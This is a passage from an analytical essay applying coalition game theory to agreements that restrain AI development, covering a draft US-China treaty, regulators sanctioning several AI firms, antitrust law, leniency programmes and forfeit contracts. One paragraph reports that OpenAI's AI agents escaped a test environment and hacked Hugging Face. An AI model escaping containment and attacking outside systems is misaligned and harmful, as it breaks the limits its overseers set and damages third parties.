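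The treaty needs both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They expect the two powers to persuade nearly all other states to join with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and to use sanctions if necessary. Taiwan could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

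This arrangement is strong against a smaller country that races alone. Both leading powers would enforce it, and their combined influence over the country's access to chips would be far more than it could resist. But past enforcement gives limited support for the threat. The draft cites Stuxnet, the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and none of these targets had nuclear weapons. It also cites North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

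A leading power with partners would be harder to stop. The Executive Council that runs the treaty would initially consist of the United States and China, and both would have to agree before inspectors could make a surprise visit to a suspected site. Either country could therefore block a visit to its own data centre or an ally's. Each could still rely on its own intelligence services and take protective action, but the threat would then be much the same as under MAIM.

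If the two leading powers wanted to race together, they might not have to break the treaty. Amendments take effect once the council's members agree, so the two could raise the limits for everyone. They also appoint and can dismiss the head of the technical body. Under the draft, amendments are meant to serve the treaty's purpose, but the two governments would decide what that purpose requires.

Other parties would keep their right to take protective action, but the council reviews such actions and can call for sanctions against a state it thinks has misused that right. The draft also guarantees the United States and China all the information the technical body receives, while the council chooses which other states may join its confidential discussions. The remaining enforcers would have less force and probably less information than the two powers they were trying to stop. Admitting more states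 to the council would help, because every member has a veto over amendments.

If the two left openly instead, they would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable their large chip clusters under supervision. The withdrawal article is written for one state leaving while the council and the technical body oversee its departure. If both founding members left together, the council would be empty unless it had added members. The other states would still have a year's warning but could do little with it.

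Scher and colleagues consider stronger barriers to withdrawal. The United States and China could install switches that let each disable the other's chips, but these would not stop the two from leaving together, because neither would want to use them. The two countries could also place important hardware in third countries, which could seize it if its owner withdrew. Those third countries would then have some power over a joint departure, provided they were willing to resist both superpowers.

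The draft also mentions the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which failed through something close to joint defection. The treaty banned most land-based missiles of intermediate range held by the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the limits. The two countries didn't coordinate these decisions, but each decision removed a restraint on the other country, and no third party could enforce the treaty.

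Scher and colleagues' main defence is that leaders who understood the danger wouldn't want to race, alone or with partners. The game partly supports this. They report that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. Suppose that a successful race by the two leading powers has a 10% chance of a disaster that only wipes out their winnings. Each then expects 9.9 instead of 12.2, slightly less than from restraint, and a disaster that killed people would make racing much worse. In a coalition of one leading power and two middle powers, each member would expect 9.5. But the treaty would need both governments to keep believing in the danger through many changes of leadership. If both stopped believing in it at about the same time, the treaty would do very little to stop them from racing.

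### Diplomacy up to November 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about these risks, but they haven't agreed to restrain AI development. In September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The American statement calls the subject "Super Intelligence", but this is the Trump administration's name for AI in general and doesn't imply an agreement to limit superintelligence.

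US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims in more detail on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to avoid misunderstandings between their systems. According to the same report, President Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

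Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Such an agreement would restrict how armed forces use AI, but a state could keep to it while racing to superintelligence. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports only that Xi called in general terms for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

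BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further, reporting an agreement to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. BigGo is a news aggregator, and Bessent's remarks in the other reports don't mention such a deal. Even if the report is right, it doesn't describe any limit on development or any penalty for breaking one, and the tests can't be applied until both are specified.

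The new channel could still affect a future arrangement. A government that can ask its rival about a suspicious event is less likely to attack by mistake. The channel would also help the two leading powers privately plan a joint departure from the arrangement, though they already have many other ways to talk. So far their rivalry makes this unlikely. For example, the American rule on chips in third countries took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

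Russia has also joined some of the talks. President Putin met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, and HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* calls this the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. They issued a joint declaration on peace that analysts considered vague. Three-power talks could add another enforcer to a future agreement, but middle powers would still have no say in it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

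## Applying the tests to AI firms

States have to enforce a restraint arrangement themselves, whereas AI firms usually answer to others, such as a regulator, their customers or the government of the country where they operate. Firms can't lawfully sabotage one another's data centres, and competition law limits what rivals may agree on. To apply the tests to firms, an analyst therefore has to find out who would punish a violation and how many firms they could punish at once.

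### Promises and threats

In September 2026 several leading AI companies promised to accept more outside scrutiny. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, describes the essay that prompted these promises, published on 12 September by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei called on the industry to slow development of its most capable models until safety research could catch up. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside each company, then coordinating limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, promised to match it.

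In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

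OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researcher Sydney Von Arx as saying that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

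AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators should keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. SecureBio's terms don't meet the condition on editorial control, and Apollo's meet it only in part.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presented its agreements as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company is to set up internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees all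 three. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord isn't legally enforceable and that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign.

None of these promises comes with a set penalty. If a firm would gain by breaking one, it can do so alone, so the promise fails even the Nash test. A firm that keeps its promise must either value the evaluation itself or fear damage to its reputation.

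Reputation is a weak deterrent against joint defection. Critics could compare OpenAI's terms with Anthropic's, but if both companies had settled for weaker terms, neither would have stood out. This could easily have happened, since CNA reports that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

Some laws do carry penalties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. An Illinois law on audits of AI developers has penalties too.

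Older laws can also apply to AI firms. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when its AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes the attorney general's claim that this was one of 80 known incidents. If a court counted each as a single violation, the penalties would total only $200,000. The state's other demands are a greater threat to OpenAI. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants the company to change its practices and surrender the profits it made from them. The state calls OpenAI's safety promises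 deceptive, so a company may be sued for breaking even a voluntary pledge.

### When a regulator can punish only two firms

OpenAI's spokesman complained that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Whether or not that defence succeeds in court, a regulator may well be unable to pursue every firm that breaks a rule. Each case occupies investigators and lawyers, possibly for years, and shutting down all the leading firms would cut off their customers.

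Consider five identical firms under a safety rule. A firm that complies gets 10. Breaking the rule brings 16, because the firm saves money and releases its models sooner, but a sanction takes away 10. The regulator always detects violations but can sanction at most two firms. If more than two break the rule, it picks two at random. When s firms break the rule, with s at least 2, each expects

16 − 10 × (2/s)

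| Firms that break the rule | Chance of a sanction for each | Payoff to each | Better than complying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 6 | No |
| 2 | 100% | 6 | No |
| 3 | 67% | 9.3 | No |
| 4 | 50% | 11 | Yes |
| 5 | 40% | 12 | Yes |

The smallest group that gains by defecting together has four firms. A group of three outnumbers the available sanctions, but each firm's risk of being sanctioned is still too high for defection to be worthwhile.

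Compliance by all five firms is a Nash equilibrium but not a strong one, because any four firms, or all five, can gain by defecting together. It also fails the coalition-proof test, because firms that left one of these defecting groups, alone or together, would each go back to a payoff of 10, which is less than they get by staying.

Universal violation is a strong equilibrium, since 12 is the highest payoff any firm can expect in this game. The five powers would all have liked to escape universal racing, but these firms don't want to escape universal violation, because the rule protects the public and the harm to the public doesn't appear in their payoffs. If firms gained from breaking the rule mainly by taking customers from those that complied, the gain would shrink when all five broke it, but four could still profit at the expense of the fifth.

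Any sanction above the gain of 6 deters a lone firm, but it has to be at least 15 to deter all five together. At 8, as few as three firms could gain by defecting together. The same arithmetic applies to the EU's fines. If the Commission could pursue only two of five equally large firms, a fine of 3% of turnover would deter all five only if breaking the rule was worth no more than 1.2% of turnover to each. The power to withdraw a model could make the real threat much stronger.

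How the regulator picks its targets also matters. If it announced a fixed order and always sanctioned the first two violators on the list, every group would contain two firms certain to be punished. Those two would expect a payoff of 6 each and refuse to join, so no group could form. The other members could try to compensate them, since a group of four still gains 4 in total and a group of five gains 10. But the payments would have to be large, and they would leave evidence of the conspiracy.

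### The diesel-engine settlement

In 1998 the American government punished nearly a whole industry. The Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* reports that seven makers of heavy-duty diesel engines agreed to spend more than $1 billion to settle charges of illegal pollution, including a civil penalty of $83.4 million, then the largest in environmental enforcement. According to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the firms had sold 1.3 million engines with "defeat devices", which let the engines pass the emissions test but switched off their emission controls on the highway.

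The government penalized the firms even though six of them accounted for 95% of the heavy-duty diesel engines sold in the United States, according to Transport Topics' *EPA Fines Diesel Engine Makers*. But their importance to the economy may have led the government to set milder terms. It didn't require a recall, only that the makers retrofit engines when they rebuilt them. The EPA estimated that redesign and retrofitting would cost more than $850 million, so most of the headline figure went toward cleaner engines. The civil penalty was about $64 per engine.

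Punishment also came late. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Engine manufacturers to pay $83.4 million in EPA fines* reports that the engines had been on sale since as early as 1988, and Transport Topics' *U.S. Urges Judge to Back EPA Engine Settlement* dates the investigation to 1997. A similar delay would eliminate deterrence in the five-firm example. If a firm gains 6 each year until the regulator acts, it gains 12 in two years, which is more than the sanction of 10, so even a lone firm would break the rule.

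The government's charges didn't depend on any agreement among the makers, and each American maker and Volvo signed a separate consent decree. The makers may not have needed an agreement, because the disputed setting saved fuel at highway speeds, and a maker that gave it up alone would have offered truckers a less efficient engine than its rivals did. The makers denied that they had broken the law, so it remains an open question how each came to use the setting.

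### A firm and its government

A regulator's threat does little to deter a firm if the regulator's own government joins the deviation. Suppose the government hosting one of the five firms wants that firm to stay ahead of foreign rivals and tells the regulator not to enforce the rule against it. The firm gets 16 instead of 6, and the government gets its lead. The two can break the rule without any other firm, but an analyst will miss this coalition unless they count the government as a separate player.

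A government that tolerates a violation can later change its mind. Transport Topics' *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test* reports that the engine makers felt betrayed by the agency, which they said had known about their designs. If they were right, they had relied on a tolerance that nobody had promised them. A firm that foresees this may want a public exemption or a government contract before it risks a violation.

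AI firms might have less to fear, because a government that wants their technology for economic or military purposes has a continuing reason to protect them. President Trump signed the accord while still supporting rapid AI development and more data centres, according to Hindustan Times. His position makes it doubtful that Washington would punish a firm merely for moving fast, though it is not evidence of a plan to break any rule.

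Such a firm would still face other authorities. California brought its case without waiting for the federal government, and at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over alleged harm from its chatbot. The European Commission can act as well, but its threat is limited because a firm can leave the European market if obeying the Commission would cost more than that market is worth.

### Parallel releases of open-weight models

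The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it. A regulator can fine the developer afterwards but can't recall the copies, so it has to deter the release. This may be harder once other developers have released theirs.

Suppose five developers are under a rule against releasing models above a certain level of capability, with the same payoffs as before. Two of them work abroad, beyond the regulator's reach, and each can gain by releasing alone. Once they do, the other three lose users to the free models, and holding back is worth only 7 to each of them instead of 10. If releasing still brings 16 before sanctions, each would expect 6 if one or two of the three released, and 9.3 if all three did. One or two would therefore hold back, but all three together now have reason to follow. They would not have released first as a group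 of three, because holding back was then worth 10. Now that it is worth 7, none of them would leave the group.

The regulator may also become less willing to punish. The first release of a dangerous model causes most of the harm, and each later model of similar ability adds less, so the regulator gains less from punishing the third developer than the first. Developers who understand this could watch one another's announcements and all release within a few weeks, without ever discussing it.

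### Parallel conduct and agreement

The two tests apply in the same way however a joint deviation comes about. But competition law treats firms that agree to act together very differently from firms that happen to reach the same decision. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Firms that behave alike without an agreement don't break it.

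The five firms in the example could all end up breaking the rule without agreeing privately to do so. A firm expects to do better by breaking the rule if it thinks that each of its four rivals has more than about a 65% chance of breaking it, independently of the others. A rumour or a few careless public statements might create such expectations, so cutting off private talk would not make the rule safe.

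The German carmakers did have an agreement. EU Reporter's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning* describes the European Commission's July 2021 finding that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded. They held regular technical meetings on a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, a French report on the AI dispute, explains that the carmakers worked together on emission technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. All of them admitted taking part. The Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen companies €875 million in total but let Daimler off because it had revealed the cartel.

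The Commission had never fined firms solely for colluding to restrict a technical development, as Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021) points out. It did not object to technical cooperation as such, and Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel* notes that EU law can permit competitors to cooperate on environmental goals as long as the cooperation isn't a cover for a cartel.

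The carmakers could have met every legal limit on emissions and still broken the law by agreeing not to compete to do better than those limits. AI firms could do something similar with the White House accord, whose signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. If they used those meetings to agree on how little outside auditing each would accept, they could all claim to be keeping the accord while together making it meaningless. Roger Alford, a former official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, warns in the Clubic report that a collective agreement not to deploy safety measures could expose AI companies to charges of manipulating quality, a theory under which competitors break the law by agreeing not to improve their products.

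### How antitrust law affects restraint and defection

American antitrust law is also an obstacle to joint restraint. Holland & Knight explain that courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as plain restrictions on output, as illegal whatever their effects, and judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms. A joint promise to slow AI development could fall into the first category, and a safety motive would then be unlikely to make it legal. Companies face less legal risk if they invest together in safety research while each sets its own timetable.

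Lawyers disagree about how serious this obstacle is. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that an agreement that prevents a catastrophe ultimately increases output, and that the law therefore protects it. But Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that they illegally agreed in public to slow down together.

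AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Officials have shown little enthusiasm. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who fears that combining regulation with an exemption would protect established firms from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety and has offered to meet any lab with a concrete concern. On this view, labs can fairly safely share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but they can't safely agree on the pace of development.

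Most of the antitrust experts who answered a survey in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan. But *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) notes that the department revived this procedure in July 2026 and withdrew a 1987 letter the next month. Such a letter also does not bind private plaintiffs or state governments, so it could not have prevented the users' suit.

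Antitrust law also makes it hard for firms to punish one another. If four firms jointly refused to deal with a fifth because it had broken a pledge, they could be accused of an illegal boycott. Each firm may still respond on its own, for example by resuming faster development, which is the punishment in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But resuming faster development gives up the restraint that the punishment is supposed to protect. Firms that want a threat with fewer side effects have to ask a government to supply it.

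Antitrust law could help deter joint defection when the firms have to agree on it first. In the five-firm example, four firms gain only 1 each by breaking the rule together, and all five gain 2 each. If an agreement to break it carried an expected penalty of more than 2 per firm, no group would find it worthwhile. The penalty would have no effect if all five firms broke the rule without an agreement, each because it expected the others to.

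## Changing an arrangement that fails

A restraint arrangement fails the coalition-proof test when some group's members would all gain by racing together and no smaller group inside it would gain by leaving. For every such group, a repair has to ensure that at least one member would not gain from racing, make leaving worthwhile for some smaller group inside it, or stop the group from forming. In the five-power example, restraint gives every power 10. The groups that need repair are the ten groups of three, whose members expect 12 each from racing together, and the five groups of four, whose members expect 16 each.

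### Making joint racing worth less than restraint

Reversing the first comparison is the most thorough repair, because an arrangement passes both tests if no group gains by breaking it. The next table shows how much each number would have to change if the others stayed the same.

| What changes | Now | Enough to deter groups of three | Enough to deter groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of restraint to each power | 10 | 12 | 16 |
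| Loss to a racer if the enforcers succeed | 20 | 25 | 50 |
| Prize | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Chance of stopping a group of three | 40% | 44% | – |
| Chance of stopping a group of four | 20% | – | 33% |

Harsher penalties work badly against large groups. A group of four faces one enforcer, which succeeds only a fifth of the time, so the loss has to rise by 30 to lower each racer's expected payoff by 6. An enforcer could probably inflict that much damage only by attacking targets other than AI projects, which carries the risk of escalation described earlier.

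Adding enforcers helps more. If a sixth identical power joins and each enforcer still adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success, four racers expect 7 each instead of 16. Only groups of five of the six powers gain, and their members expect 12 each. But the sixth power could also join the racers, and it helps only if it would actually strike. In some models of alliances, extra members leave the fighting to others.

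Countries can raise the value of restraint without threatening more force. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would offer its members security and access to AI infrastructure. In *Part III* of their study of safeguards built into AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that a country behind in the race could offer concessions until the leading country preferred an agreement.

Giving all five powers 16 would require an extra 30 in total. Favouring a few requires less, because a group can't form if one member refuses. If two powers get 16, a third gets 12 and the other two still get 10, every group of three or four includes a power that doesn't gain. This requires only an extra 14. But the powers can't deter every group just by redistributing what they have. Restraint is worth only 50 in total, and even the division with the smallest total that would deter them all (16, 16, 12, 8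 and 4) adds up to 56.

Identical powers would also resent such unequal treatment, and the arrangement would fail if they could make side payments. A group of four that includes all three favoured powers gets 54 in total from restraint and 64 from racing, so it could compensate the members that would otherwise refuse to race.

### Paying members to leave a racing group

A cheaper way to fix the arrangement is to leave joint racing profitable but make it unsafe for the racers to trust each other. Suppose a fund pays b to any member of a racing group who reports the group and returns to restraint. The table shows how large b must be for members to gain by leaving, alone or together.

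| Members who return | Payoff to each in a group of three, before the reward | Reward must exceed | Payoff to each in a group of four, before the reward | Reward must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | – | – | 8 | 8 |

A reward above 6 gives any single member of a group of three a reason to leave. If two members can plan to leave together, a reward above 4 is enough. A group of four breaks up only if the reward is above 8, and just above 8, only three members leaving together would gain. With b at 9, each of the three gets 17 instead of 16. None of them would go back to racing, because one who did so alone would get 8, and two who did so together would get 12 each.

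Restraint then passes the coalition-proof test, because in every group that could gain by racing, some members would break the group's plan. It still fails the strong test, because three or four powers would gain by racing if they all kept to their plan.

A report might also give the enforcers the exact target. If reporting guaranteed that they stopped the race, the member that reported would keep its 10, and one member would leave a group of three for any payment above 2 and a group of four for any payment above 6. But in the original calculation, a fund that paid only the first member to report would need more than 12 to break up a group of four.

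If the reward works, nobody races and the fund pays nothing. But three powers could collect the reward by pretending to start a race, reporting one another and returning to restraint, and they would finish with 19 each. To prevent this, the fund should pay only if another member of the group is still racing. At least one member would then have to keep racing and take the punishment, and a lone racer expects only 4.

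Nobody would volunteer to be the racer unless the informers shared their rewards. If they did, the reward meant to break up groups would give people a reason to form them. A pair with one racer and one informer would expect 21 in total, compared with 20 from restraint, and a group of four with three informers would expect 55, compared with 40.

One answer is to fund the reward from the racers who stay behind. The reward then only moves money within the group, so the pair's total falls to 12 and the staged defection is no longer profitable. But one racer that had already lost its data centres would owe three informers 27, and a racer that won the race would pay nobody.

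Companies might stage confessions too. *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) models firms that collude on several products. These firms may form "sacrificial cartels" in the less valuable products and confess to those, because this can make convictions in the valuable ones less likely. Two AI powers could similarly expose a minor joint project to win trust while hiding a serious one.

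### What leniency programmes have achieved

Competition authorities have used a version of this remedy for decades. Under a leniency programme, the first cartel member to confess and hand over evidence escapes some or all of its punishment. Daimler did so in the diesel-exhaust case. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a larger example, the European truck cartel, in which MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel. Some programmes also pay informers. Spagnolo, in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, reviews proposals to reward the first firm or manager who brings hard evidence of an undiscovered cartel.

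Leniency has produced many confessions, but it is harder to tell whether it has prevented cartels, because nobody can count the ones that stay hidden. A rise in convictions could mean that the authorities catch a larger share of cartels, or that more firms form them because they expect to escape punishment by confessing. Spagnolo and Marvão warn in *Cartels and Leniency* that an authority can use generous terms to win many convictions while deterring fewer cartels.

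Researchers therefore look for indirect signs, such as changes in how many cartels the authorities discover and how long they had lasted. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, applied a model of this kind to 20 years of American cases, and the results were consistent with better detection and stronger deterrence. A similar study by Brenner found no significant increase in deterrence after the European Union introduced its programme in 1996. The evidence on repeat offending is not encouraging either. According to FREE Policy Briefs, 89 of the 510 cartel members fined by the European Commission between 1998 and 2014 were multiple offenders, and this count excludes any later cartels that were never discovered.

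*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) describes a laboratory experiment, a setting in which researchers can see every cartel. Pairs of people played rival firms over many rounds. They could form a cartel by discussing prices, and then each chose a price. Each earned 100 at the competitive price and 180 at the best cartel price. A player who undercut the cartel price could earn 296 and leave the partner with 20. Players could report the cartel both before and after they saw each other's prices, so a player could undercut the partner and report the cartel in the same round.

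| Rule | Cartels | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Fines without leniency | Fewer than with no enforcement | Higher on average than with no enforcement |
| Fines with leniency for the first to report | Fewer still | Lower than with fines alone, but not lower than with no enforcement |
| Rewards paid from the partner's fine | Some still formed, and players systematically reported them | Competitive level |

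Fines alone backfired because a player whose partner cheated could report the cartel, accepting a fine in order to punish the partner. This threat helped cartels keep prices high. Under leniency, fewer cartels formed, but those that did were more stable. Bigoni and colleagues think players expected especially low prices after a betrayal and a report, and so had less reason to betray. With rewards, most of the remaining cartels were attempts to collect a reward at the partner's expense. These players could not share a reward, so the experiment provides little evidence about staged defections by partners who can.

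Two earlier experiments gave different results. Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten had groups of three play a single round and found that leniency deterred cartels, but that rewards added no further deterrence. Hinloopen and Soetevent used repeated play and found that leniency reduced both cartels and prices, but did not stop players from forming cartels again after a conviction. In Bigoni and colleagues' experiment, players almost never re-formed a cartel after one of them had cheated and reported it under leniency. Rewards may work better when players have time to learn that a partner might betray them.

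Bigoni and colleagues found evidence for this explanation in a separate experiment, *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence*. High fines combined with immunity for the first to report strongly deterred cartels, even when the authority had no chance of discovering one on its own. Participants stayed out of cartels mainly because they distrusted their partners. Similarly, a reporting reward could deter a hidden AI project that outsiders may be unable to find, provided that a report would lead to a heavy penalty.

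*The Effectiveness of Leniency Programs when Firms choose the Degree of Collusion* (Emons, 2020) presents a model in which leniency has no effect on sufficiently patient firms and may even increase collusion. Firms in a leniency programme also answer to an authority that can fine them all, whereas a government that confessed to a secret AI project would have to trust its rivals to pay it and not to attack it.

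Rewarding individuals may be more realistic. A joint project by several governments would employ thousands of people, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies partly on whistleblowers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) finds that whistleblowers in at least 87% of its cases had some moral motive, and that 57% to 67% suffered retaliation. Asylum might therefore attract more reports than money would. But one person may not know enough. *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026), a study of construction firms in Ticino, Switzerland, that rigged their bids to look competitive, notes that informers have often attended only some of a cartel's meetings.

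### Penalties agreed in advance

A racing group that wins can refuse to pay any fine. Powers could avoid this problem by handing over deposits before anyone races, with a racer losing its deposit whether or not the enforcers stop the race. A guaranteed loss of 6 deters a group of four as much as an extra loss of 30 that the group suffers only a fifth of the time.

*Preplay Losing Contracts* studies agreements of this kind, in which players promise to give something up if they defect. It begins with two suspects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each serves one year if neither confesses and five if both do. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves ten years. Before the interrogation, they agree that anyone who confesses will serve six extra years. A lone confessor now serves six years instead of none, and two confessors serve eleven each. Silence is now better for each suspect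 whatever the other does, so neither confesses and nobody serves the extra years.

The main theorem extends this to any number of players. When each player has two choices, each player's forfeit must be slightly more than the most that player could gain by defecting under any combination of the others' choices. Cooperation is then the only Nash equilibrium, and it is also a strong equilibrium, even if players can pay one another.

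The theorem depends on a narrow definition of the n-player Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever the other players do, any two players must face an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma with each other, so they always do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The five-power game doesn't fit this definition, because if one power is already racing, two others get 8 each if they both show restraint and 12 each if they both join the race.

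Outside the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same formula can fail. In the paper's example, three players get 8 each if all cooperate, a lone defector gets 3, and two defectors get 11 each. A player never gains more than 1 by defecting while the others' choices stay fixed, so the formula sets the forfeit at 2, including a margin of 1. Cooperation becomes the only Nash equilibrium, but two players who defect together still get 9 each instead of 8. A forfeit of at least 3 would be needed to deter them.

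In the five-power example, the formula gives a larger forfeit than is needed to deter every group. A power gains most from racing when three others race, because it then gets 16 instead of 4. A forfeit just above 12 therefore makes restraint the best choice whatever the others do, and no group gains by racing. A forfeit just above 6 would also deter every group, but it would do less to end a race that had already started. If four powers were already racing, each would get almost 10 after the forfeit and only 4 if it alone stopped.

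Neither amount is enough if a racer can buy off the enforcers. A racer that paid all four to stand aside would win 100 and forfeit about 12. The contract would also need a forfeit for refusing to strike, which brings back the problem of who would punish an enforcer that refuses.

Where the forfeited money goes also matters. Suppose three players get 7, 7 and 11 from cooperation, and 16, 5 and 3 if the first defects. To prove its good faith, the first promises to pay the second 10 if it defects, which changes the payoffs to 6, 15 and 3. But now the second player wants the first to defect. If the second hands back 2 of the 10, they get 8 and 13, and both do better than under cooperation. The penalty has created a new coalition. *Preplay Losing Contracts* therefore has an outside agent collect the forfeits or make sure they are destroyed, so that no player keeps them.

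A regulator or court could hold a bond from each AI company. States would have to find a custodian for their money or hardware, perhaps a country outside the agreement. That custodian might have to refuse demands from four of the five powers, with only the fifth supporting it. Deposits can also discourage powers from joining. The contract can be written to take effect only if everyone signs, so that no power benefits by staying out while the others bind themselves, but then a single refusal prevents the agreement.

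### Seeing a joint breach sooner

Verification gives enforcers more time, either to strike before the racers succeed or to start programmes of their own, but it doesn't change the prize or the penalty. As shown earlier, an even chance that the others respond in time by racing too is enough to deter groups of four.

Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain records, intelligence, data on electricity use and surprise inspections to locate AI chips. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant mechanisms that could report how the chips were being used. Aarne and Petrie describe one such mechanism, a second processor inside the chip's secure casing that could prove to other countries what the chip had done, or block forbidden uses.

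If the processor only reports how it is used, a country that leaves the agreement keeps all its chips and can immediately put them to forbidden uses, as can every other country. The resulting race could be faster and more dangerous than the one the agreement prevented. If the processor blocks forbidden uses, leaving is much harder, but a country that secretly bypasses the block gains a large advantage over rivals whose chips are still restricted.

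Fast detection may deter a country from defecting alone but not from defecting with a partner. In Aarne and Petrie's two-player model, described earlier, a lone defector needs about a 75% chance of winning. If two partners split the extra gain, so that victory was worth 1.25 to each instead of 1.5, they would need an 89% chance. Two leading powers with one weak rival might well have that chance, even if inspectors noticed the breach early.

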